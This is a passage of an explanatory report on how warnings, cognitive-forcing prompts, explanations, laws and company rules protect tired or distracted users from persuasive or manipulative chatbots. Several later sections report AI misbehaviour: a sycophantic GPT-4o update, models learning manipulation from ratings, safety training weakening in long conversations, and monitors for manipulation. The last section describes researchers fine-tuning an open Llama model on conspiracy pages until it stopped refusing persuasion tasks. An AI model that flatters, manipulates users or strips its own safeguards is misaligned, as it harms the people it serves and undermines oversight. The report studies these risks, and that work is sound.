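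Vance and colleagues review earlier experiments that suggest how much repetition can reduce people's attention to messages. In one, people repeatedly saw the same dialog box in quick succession, and only 14% immediately recognised that its text had changed. In another, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those said afterwards that they did so because they saw warnings every day. That explanation is self-reported, and some may have wanted an excuse.

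Vance and colleagues also tested warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or wobbling as they appeared. Eye tracking showed that attention to these warnings still declined, but about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly over the week, than attention to warnings that did not change.

They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw about five permission warnings a day while installing apps on their phones. People became considerably less likely to heed the warnings, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary of the work from the researchers' university, reports that small changes in appearance made people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time".

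Habituation to an AI label matters when the label contains new information. A user who already knows that chatbots make mistakes does not need to reread that warning. But the purpose behind a persuasive chatbot can differ between conversations, so if every chatbot displayed its purpose in the same kind of box, users who had stopped reading the box would miss the change.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure might work less well once people get used to it. Each participant had only one conversation, so nobody knows how quickly this would happen. People might pay more attention to a message they seldom see than to one that appears in every chat, which is an argument for showing disclosures of intent only on chatbots that are meant to persuade.

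### How inattention could dilute a disclosure

A simple calculation shows how much protection could disappear if fewer people noticed the disclosure of intent. Suppose that it worked only on people who noticed it, and that recalling it afterwards is a good measure of noticing it. Then:

average reduction in persuasion = share who notice × reduction among those who notice

In the experiment, the average reduction was 6.8 points and 79.1% of people recalled the disclosure. Dividing 6.8 by 0.791 gives a reduction of about 8.6 points among those who recalled it. If only 20% of people noticed the disclosure in everyday use, the average reduction would be 0.20 × 8.6, or about 1.7 points. The table applies the same calculation to other shares, starting from the 13.1-point shift among people who saw only the AI label. All the shares except the experiment's 79% are invented.

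| Share who notice | Average reduction (points) | Remaining shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 12.7 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made a similar estimate from their data, also allowing for the 1.4% of people in the AI-label group who wrongly remembered a disclosure of intent. They arrived at 8.57 points, with a wide margin of error of roughly 5 to 12 points. With 20% noticing, that range corresponds to an average reduction of 1.0 to 2.4 points.

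The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on the fifth of participants who could not recall it. That is doubtful, because they had also spent at least 10 seconds on the page, and a banner stayed on screen throughout the chat. They could have read the disclosure, become more cautious and then forgotten why. In the razor experiment, recall was a poor guide to people's attitudes.

Comparing people who recalled the disclosure with those who did not cannot settle the question either, because the researchers randomly assigned the disclosure but not whether people remembered it. People who remembered it may have been more attentive or more sceptical to begin with. Resisting the chatbot might also have made the disclosure more memorable.

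Suppose instead that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points for everyone who saw it, whether or not they remembered it. If only 20% of people saw it in everyday use, the average reduction would be about 1.4 points, close to 1.7. The result depends much more on how many people see the disclosure than on whether they remember it. But if a glance is enough to make people cautious, the disclosure could protect many more people than would remember it in a survey.

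Both versions also assume that people who notice a disclosure in everyday use would benefit as much as people did in the experiment. Distracted people may benefit less, as the errors people made in the brain scanner suggest. If those who noticed the disclosure got only half the protection, the 1.7 points would shrink to about 0.9. But the few people who notice a small banner may be unusually wary of being misled and could make better use of it than average. Distraction could also change how persuasive the chatbot is.

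Such dilution could hide the benefit of a useful disclosure. Given how much opinions varied in the experiment, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 1.7 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had about 500. A field trial of the same size would probably find no significant effect, even if the disclosure greatly helped everyone who read it. Researchers running such a trial should therefore record whether people looked at the disclosure, for example with eye tracking, and randomly vary how prominent it is.

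## Prompts that make users stop and think

People can overlook or ignore a label, but cognitive forcing makes them do some thinking of their own before they can accept an AI answer. The method comes from medicine, where doctors might have to work through a checklist or rule out another illness before making a diagnosis. Similarly, a chatbot could ask people what they know about a fund's charges before it recommends the fund.

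### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing for AI advice. In one, people chose their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Each version is meant to work in a different way. People who have already chosen an answer notice when the AI disagrees, and may want to know why. People who are waiting for the AI's suggestion may come up with a guess to compare with it. People who asked for a suggestion may take more interest in the reasons for it.

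The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace on a quarter of the questions. Each participant used two versions of the system. Besides the forcing versions, some versions showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one gave no AI help. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace.

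| | No AI | Suggestion shown straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On questions the AI got wrong, forcing people to stop and think reduced the share who accepted its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). It recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether making people decide, wait or click works best.

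Forcing people to think did not make them more accurate overall, apparently because they rejected some good suggestions as well as bad ones. Judging by the table, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right. Forcing people to think about every answer would therefore make them less accurate overall if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. However, the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

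### Who benefits and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking (those high in "need for cognition"). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also describes earlier work as showing that these people gain more from forcing. If so, forcing would help the least motivated users least.

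The 2021 results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The researchers split participants at the median score on a four-question scale. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing reduced acceptance of its choice from 77% to 57% in the upper half and from 50% to 37% in the lower half. Only the drop in the upper half was statistically significant, but the relative drop was about 26% in both halves, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the groups differed. Forcing also helped both halves identify the right ingredient, by 21 points in the upper half and 17 in the lower.

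The gap was proportionally larger for the full task, which included finding the best replacement. Forcing raised success from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. Perhaps it led both groups to doubt the AI, but the people who enjoyed thinking were more likely to go on and find the best answer. Shaw and Nave's hurried puzzle-solvers had a similar problem when they rejected the chatbot's answer without finding the right one.

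People also handled wrong suggestions best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The dislike came mainly from those high in need for cognition, who rated their wish to use the system at 3.44 out of 5 with forcing and 3.75 without it (p = 0.03). The others rated it at 3.86 and 3.73, a difference that could easily be chance. That is mildly encouraging, since people who need a push to think did not seem to resent it. But participants were being paid to stay, while someone at home can switch to a chatbot that answers at once.

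The experiment probably provides little evidence about the least motivated users. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because more than half of their answers replaced ingredients that were not on the plate. Some may have misunderstood the task, but others were probably clicking through without looking.

### Newer tests of forcing

Checking a long AI answer takes more decisions than choosing an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a mistake that carried through to the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third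 group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Yet people rated the what-if question as more helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which prompts protect them.

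Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but one of their analyses suggests the opposite. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who answered the question had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The same analysis shows people doing better on the plans with mistakes, although their raw scores on those plans were worse. The researchers may therefore have accidentally swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback in this analysis. If so, the question did work better than no question, but the published figures are not enough to be sure.

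Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of a biased AI. Three designs meant to make users stop and think failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that a recommendation can look reasonable for one patient even if the system treats a whole group of patients too harshly, so thinking harder about that patient may not expose the bias.

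A change in the AI's wording worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased AI gave recommendations, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. Users didn't have to take an extra step, although they still had to make the decision themselves.

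### A warning at the moment of manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment compared requiring a response with showing a warning that people could dismiss. Their system, AI Watchdog, monitors a conversation and shows an animated dog beside it. When the system detects manipulation, the dog barks and the system displays the suspected tactic and a question about the reply.

The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were meant to be manipulative. In one, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. In others, it flattered the user or claimed to have human memories.

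The researchers assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups had a briefing on manipulative tactics before the conversation, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups had the barking dog, and one of these had to type a response to every warning before continuing. The last group had no protection.

| | Followed the chatbot's steering | p-value compared with no protection |
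|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Warning | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Warning with a required response | 63.0% | 0.147 |

The simple warning cut compliance by 18 percentage points. The share of people who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. The warning that required a response did not differ significantly from having no protection or from the simple warning (p = 0.194).

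This suggests that a low-effort warning can protect people, and that making them write a response may add no protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues speculate that writing used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention or cognitive load.

The frequency of the warnings may also have mattered. The software's error rates imply that people in both warning groups saw about 13 warnings in 28 replies, roughly a third of them on replies that were not meant to be manipulative. Having to write something each time could become a chore. The system accepted any text, so someone who was fed up could type a single letter and continue.

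The experiment had only 30 people in each group, too few to show that requiring a response makes a warning less effective. By a rough calculation, the warning that required a response could have had any effect from none to an 18-point reduction, the same as the estimate for the simple warning. Researchers would need about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point difference between the two warnings.

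Participants could click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. People who saw the simple warning also reported no more manipulation afterwards than people without protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as further evidence that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate. If so, a warning might help a tired person even if they don't recognise the manipulation.

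The low rate of flagging is weaker evidence for this than it looks. People busy planning a trip had little reason to report a message, especially if the dog had just barked at it. They may have noticed the problem and chosen another hotel without flagging the message.

The warning may also have made people suspicious in general. The compliance figures cover only choices where the chatbot was steering people, so it is unclear whether the dog also made people reject good suggestions. Nobody had to pay for the trip or stay in the hotel, which would have made it easy to go against the chatbot. But in a larger experiment, DISARM's flags beneath manipulative messages also reduced the chatbot's influence, so well-timed warnings probably do help.

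A warning like this requires users to read a sentence or two and reconsider one choice. It gives them some ability to do so by showing where to look and what might be wrong, but little motivation beyond the sense that something needs attention. It also appears in the middle of a task, and Jenkins and colleagues found that people were most likely to ignore messages at that point. A dog that barks between replies may avoid some of that problem, but not for someone who is also watching television.

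### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation can help users to check an answer, but only if checking it is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In a simplified form, people check an answer if:

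chance that checking reveals an error × cost of the error > effort of checking

Tiredness or distraction makes checking harder, and indifference makes an error seem less serious, so all three make users less likely to check. An explanation that makes checking easy could help tired people and also those who are only slightly motivated.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve, but made no clear difference in the small or medium ones.

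The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted its wrong answers about as often as when it gave no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of its wrong answers. Only 15 people saw that version, but it shows that an explanation can be effective when it makes the mistake obvious.

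Chatbots usually explain their answers in prose, which is closer to the written directions than to the highlighted route. A chatbot could spend several paragraphs explaining why a fund is a good choice without revealing that the exit fee is missing. A short table of charges with "exit fee: not checked" would make the gap much easier to see. But someone has to decide in advance to include exit fees in the table, and few questions have errors as easy to see as a highlighted route that crosses a wall.

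Links to sources also make answers easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which clickable sources, unlike explanations, encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Users still have to follow the link, and a chatbot can invent a source.

Helping people check an answer may work better than making them do more of the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which leave users to work out the rest, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting short texts. It found that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

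Easy explanations may also suit people who dislike thinking. In the medium mazes, the highlighted route seemed to help people more if they were lower in need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for forcing. However, the maze finding was exploratory, and the predicted relationship did not appear in the hardest mazes.

Explanations can help people check an AI's answer, but they don't help someone who has no interest in the answer. In another of the maze experiments, raising the bonus for a correct answer from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced overreliance, so motivation still matters when an explanation is available.

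### Training before the conversation

Training takes effort before people use a chatbot, when they may be more alert. One kind, called inoculation or prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulation so they can recognise the real thing later. In the game *Bad News*, for instance, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them distrust everything.

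People may not use what this kind of training teaches them unless something prompts them to. In five other studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, with 7,286 participants, training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. That prompt takes only a moment to read, so combining it with earlier training might suit tired users.

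Nearly all of this evidence comes from posts and other fixed content, whereas a chatbot can mix manipulation with useful help and respond to the user's doubts. In the AI Watchdog experiment, two groups had a briefing, and one of them also did a writing exercise. Neither group differed significantly from the group without protection. But the two did about equally well, and when they are combined, compliance was about 12 points lower than without protection (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 20). The researchers did not plan that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that the briefing helped. The writing exercise seems to have added nothing.

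Training also has to work when users are distracted. Jenkins and colleagues taught participants about malicious permission requests. Participants judged the requests less accurately while remembering a code, but still got about 77% right. A test of training on tired users would need a longer gap between the lesson and the conversation.

Short AI literacy lessons usually cover how chatbots work and why they make mistakes, and give less practice at spotting particular tactics. A lesson that says only that AI can be wrong is much like a label that people read once, though it might still motivate them to check. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with such a message, which was meant to make people evaluate AI recommendations critically. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed a disease, first with help from an AI that made systematic errors and then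 alone. The warning made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

Those participants could check the AI by looking at the colour of the cells in front of them, and the warning gave them a reason to do so. But someone who does not know that funds can charge exit fees would need a lesson on investing as well as one about AI. A useful lesson might teach one easy habit, such as looking up the charges before moving any money.

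Lessons may also work less well than prompts given at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which cognitive forcing improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about errors in reasoning. During a busy shift, a doctor may find it easier to use a checklist on the desk than to remember a lesson from months ago.

### Does forcing add load or replace motivation?

Forcing users to stop and think might harm the people it is meant to protect, because exhausted or distracted people have the least capacity for extra work. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites evidence that forcing can make people defer to automation more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A defender of forcing can reply that many people accept bad answers because they lack the motivation to think about them. A prompt that makes them look can replace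 that motivation, provided they are able to spot the mistake.

There is little evidence that forcing adds much load. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the task about as difficult with forcing as with an immediate suggestion (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5). Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in reported workload between their groups (p = 0.39). But neither study required participants to be tired or distracted, and a question that feels easy to a rested, undistracted person may be too much for someone at the end of a night shift.

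The mental load that forcing adds also depends on the design. Waiting 30 seconds takes no mental effort, and thinking during the wait takes little extra time. But the wait works only if people use it to think, and someone with the television on will probably watch that instead. Clicking to see an answer is almost as easy, but gives an uninterested user no reason to think after the click. Deciding first demands the most, since people who know nothing about funds may only be able to guess.

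The case for forcing also depends on people thinking when a prompt requires a response. But Ghosh and colleagues' questions had no right or wrong answers, and AI Watchdog accepted any text. Forcing can replace motivation only if a thoughtful response is almost as easy to give as a careless one. "What would it cost to leave this fund after a year?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Are you sure?", and it also draws attention to the missing fee. But users who cannot find the answer would be unable to continue, and they might resent the chatbot for making them look for it.

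The objection is therefore more convincing for people who are distracted or exhausted, while the reply is more convincing for people who are alert but uninterested. The engineering students checked a faulty aid carefully even after 20 hours awake, which suggests that some tired people can also make the effort if they have a reason to. If the objection is right, forcing should help distracted people less than attentive ones, and if the reply is right, it should help uninterested people at least as much as interested ones.

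Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would reduce users' mental effort and annoyance. But a developer would need to predict which answers are likely to be wrong, and a system that could do that might also be able to correct or withhold those answers without any effort from the user.

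## Laws, company rules and safeguards built into the model

The law partly determines whether a developer corrects bad answers itself or leaves users to catch them. Lawmakers often write with a typical user in mind, and the more careful they assume that user is, the more a company can rely on labels and warnings.

### The average consumer

In the EU, courts and regulators judge most commercial practices by their likely effect on the "average consumer", who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Court of Justice developed this standard, which is now part of the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, describe it as a balance between protecting consumers and promoting free trade.

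The average-consumer standard assumes someone reasonably observant and circumspect, which a person half watching television late at night is not, but courts can apply it flexibly. Nobody has to prove that a practice would mislead a certain percentage of people. Courts use their own judgment about how a typical consumer would react, and the European Commission has advised them to draw on behavioural research. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice held that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions.

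This flexibility could help or hurt inattentive users. In a study by Jenkins and colleagues, nearly four in five participants ignored a browser message that appeared while they were watching a video. A court could take this as evidence that a typical person overlooks warnings that appear in the middle of a task. Another court could accept the figure but still decide that a reasonably observant person would have read the message. It is also unclear whether courts will treat tiredness or distraction as the same kind of constraint as a cognitive bias.

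When a practice is likely to affect a vulnerable group in particular, the directive has authorities judge it from the viewpoint of that group's average member. But it defines these groups by mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, which are mostly lasting traits, so a healthy adult who is exhausted for one evening does not obviously belong to any of them.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues that this misses how vulnerability works online. It lists exhaustion alongside financial pressure, emotional distress and loneliness as situations that may change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Companies can infer these weaknesses from people's behaviour and adapt to them.

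### Tiredness under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence since February 2025. One of these bans, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Tiredness and distraction are not on the list, and the Commission reads the list as complete.

The ban can cover temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, so tiredness is not ruled out just because it passes. But the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, and the same reasoning would exclude tiredness after a bad night's sleep.

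Article 5(1)(a) is more promising because it depends on the technique used rather than on who the victim is. It applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

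According to the Commission, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. Exhaustion is one such factor. The Commission also lists misdirection as a subliminal technique, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. It gives the further example of a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A chatbot would be doing much the same if it noticed a user's typing errors at 2 a.m. and chose that moment to promote an expensive fund.

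The law gives tired people some protection from companies that set out to exploit their tiredness, but much less from a chatbot that treats everyone alike. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. They can assess the effect on particular people instead when that test does not work, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised.

The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban further. If the fund in the savings example had a 5% exit fee, someone who had moved €10,000 would lose €500 by leaving. Regulators can consider how many people a system harms, but the Commission says the effect on each individual must still be significant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, so a practice that costs each person a small amount may break consumer law without breaching the AI Act.

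The savings answer also left out the fee by mistake. The Commission considers that a system that incidentally gives false or misleading information may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if its provider has told users about its limitations, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A banner could therefore help the company's legal defence even if the user never reads it.

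But labels are not a complete defence. The Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may sometimes distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and the ban also covers influence that people recognise but cannot resist. This is realistic, because many shoppers still chose sponsored books when the researchers had labelled them.

The guidelines mention fatigue as something AI can usefully detect. A system that detects that a driver is drowsy and suggests a rest is not exploiting a vulnerability. A chatbot could likewise suggest that a tired user leave a large transfer until the morning.

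### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people are told, by the time of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. The exception is when this would be obvious to someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is again the average-consumer standard, and it lets a company omit the notice if an attentive person would not need it.

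In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify EU technology law. The proposal would delay parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, and give providers of existing systems longer to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. It would not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

This duty might help someone who is too distracted to realise that a voice on the phone is synthetic. It does little to reduce persuasion by a chatbot that people already know is a chatbot, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment showed. Article 50 does not prescribe a particular interface, so companies can use a much less prominent notice than the one in that experiment.

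Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisers to identify an ad as political, name its sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain the main criteria. Similar rules for persuasive AI would give people more useful information. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, so that companies cannot simply misstate their purpose. Even then, a distracted user might not read an accurate disclosure.

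### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the substance of the directive and adds rules on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and personalisation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

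The proposal would extend the definition of vulnerability beyond disability, age and credulity to any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Severe sleep deprivation could qualify because it affects judgment. Ordinary evening tiredness probably would not, because of the word "gravity", and someone who is simply not interested in funds has no impairment.

Another provision would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, while this one would apply to any trader with an online interface. It would help inattentive users more than a warning does, because it removes the trick instead of relying on people to spot it. The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal, including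 fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Regulators would not have to show how such a design affected an average consumer.

The Commission chose a weaker remedy for addictive features. In Article 17, it recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but Domínguez de Olazábal points out that the article mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly over concerns about business models and consumers' experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will make the new controls hard to use, as they did with cookie banners.

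An off switch depends on the user less than a warning does, because people can set it once, when they are alert, and it keeps protecting them when they are tired. It helps people less if they have little interest in their settings, since they may never look for it. A protective default would cover them too.

The proposal does less about persuasion that targets a person's state of mind. It would ban some harmful personalised pricing where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable, but traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this ban is missing from the article on advertising.

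### Reminders in California and New York

Two American states require companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to repeat their disclosures. Both laws exempt bots that businesses use only for customer service.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, requires operators to notify adults only if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and tell them to take a break.

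There is little direct evidence on these reminders. Their statement that the chatbot is not human will probably reduce persuasion as little as the AI label did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, since people who chat with a companion app usually know they are talking to an AI.

Telling users to take a break is a better idea for tired people because they only have to stop, not find the flaw in an argument. If they do stop, they may return less tired. But someone absorbed in a conversation can dismiss the message in a second, and a person who asks one question about savings will never see it. California also requires the message only for minors, so tired adults may not get it.

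### What companies forbid their models to do

Company rules for a model's behaviour are the simplest safeguards that need no attention from the user. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for instance with false urgency.

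Both documents define manipulation mainly by the method used, much as the Commission does. Anthropic adds the useful test that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A model could apply this test without knowing whether the user is paying attention, but the test would miss some kinds of influence that inattentive people may be prone to. For example, a model would have no reason to be uncomfortable disclosing that it gave a long list of relevant facts, yet the list may sway a reader who notices only its length.

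A rule also protects users only if the model follows it, and the business that deploys the model may want the model to break it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr built their persuasive chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so OpenAI's rules evidently did not prevent a customer from using the model as a covert advocate. This was a supervised experiment, and OpenAI prohibits using its models for political campaigning, but the prohibition works only if OpenAI detects and stops customers who ignore it.

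The European Commission expects providers to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable manipulation rather than rely on terms of use alone. This applies even if nobody intended the model to manipulate. A model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn better ratings during training.

### Training against flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release specifically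 measured sycophancy.

Training a model not to flatter should protect tired users at least as well as alert ones, because it changes the reply before anyone reads it. It may also be more promising than warning users, since a banner about flattery did not clearly change how people saw their conflicts. But if the training uses ratings from people who are tired or in a hurry, they may reward whatever sounds agreeable and confident, and the model will learn to produce more of it. Zhou and colleagues found that even the raters developers rely on prefer text without expressions of uncertainty. Developers could reduce the problem by giving more weight to raters who have time to check the facts, or to users' opinions of an answer a week later.

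### Testing for persuasion before release

Companies disagree on whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they test for before release. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

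Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause harm on a severe scale. This is a sensible priority for a policy about catastrophes, but a model could stay below the threshold even if it persuaded many tired people to choose slightly worse investment funds.

The result of a persuasion test depends heavily on its design. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 people read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to abolish the penny. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did (d = −0.01). A company that relied on this test might have concluded that its model was harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues found substantial shifts with later models, which could argue with people for several minutes.

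Participants' attention may also matter. Like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, this one used paid participants from Prolific. If they are more attentive than the public, they may be easier to influence when a model persuades through facts and harder when it relies on confidence or length, so a test could exaggerate or understate the danger. Developers could find out by repeating part of each test with participants who have a second task to do. The extra cost would be modest for a company that already runs such experiments.

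### Monitoring and long conversations

Developers can also monitor conversations with software that looks for manipulation. The software can display a warning, as AI Watchdog does, or block or rewrite the reply without involving the user.

Blocking is harder to get right, because manipulation is probably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reply in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million replies, it would flag 900 manipulative ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. A company could not reasonably block all of those replies. It might show a warning instead, which leaves the user partly responsible for judging the reply, or raise the threshold for flagging and let more manipulation through.

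A monitor that examines one reply at a time may also miss influence that builds up gradually. For example, a chatbot might praise one fund and describe its rivals without enthusiasm, yet never write a sentence that looks manipulative.

Long conversations are a problem for most of these safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its models' safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could weaken as a conversation went on. In its example, a model correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

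Some of the added risk in longer conversations would exist even if the model never got worse at following its rules. If each reply had a 1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, a conversation with five replies would contain a violation about 5% of the time, and one with 100 replies about 63% of the time.

Users probably also get more tired over a long conversation. The model's safeguards may therefore be weakest when the user is least able to compensate, and tests of only a few turns would not reveal this. Developers could restart long conversations from a short summary, or have a separate system check late replies more strictly. Neither measure would require the user to do anything, although a summary might lose details the user cares about.

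### Models outside the rules

Company rules do not bind people who run their own models. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* shows how someone can remove the safeguards built into an openly available model. The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. With 8 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a good home computer.

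The altered model still refused some instructions to make texts more persuasive. The researchers trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories until it complied, and then on a collection of persuasive arguments that Anthropic had released as part of its safety research into how persuasive models are.

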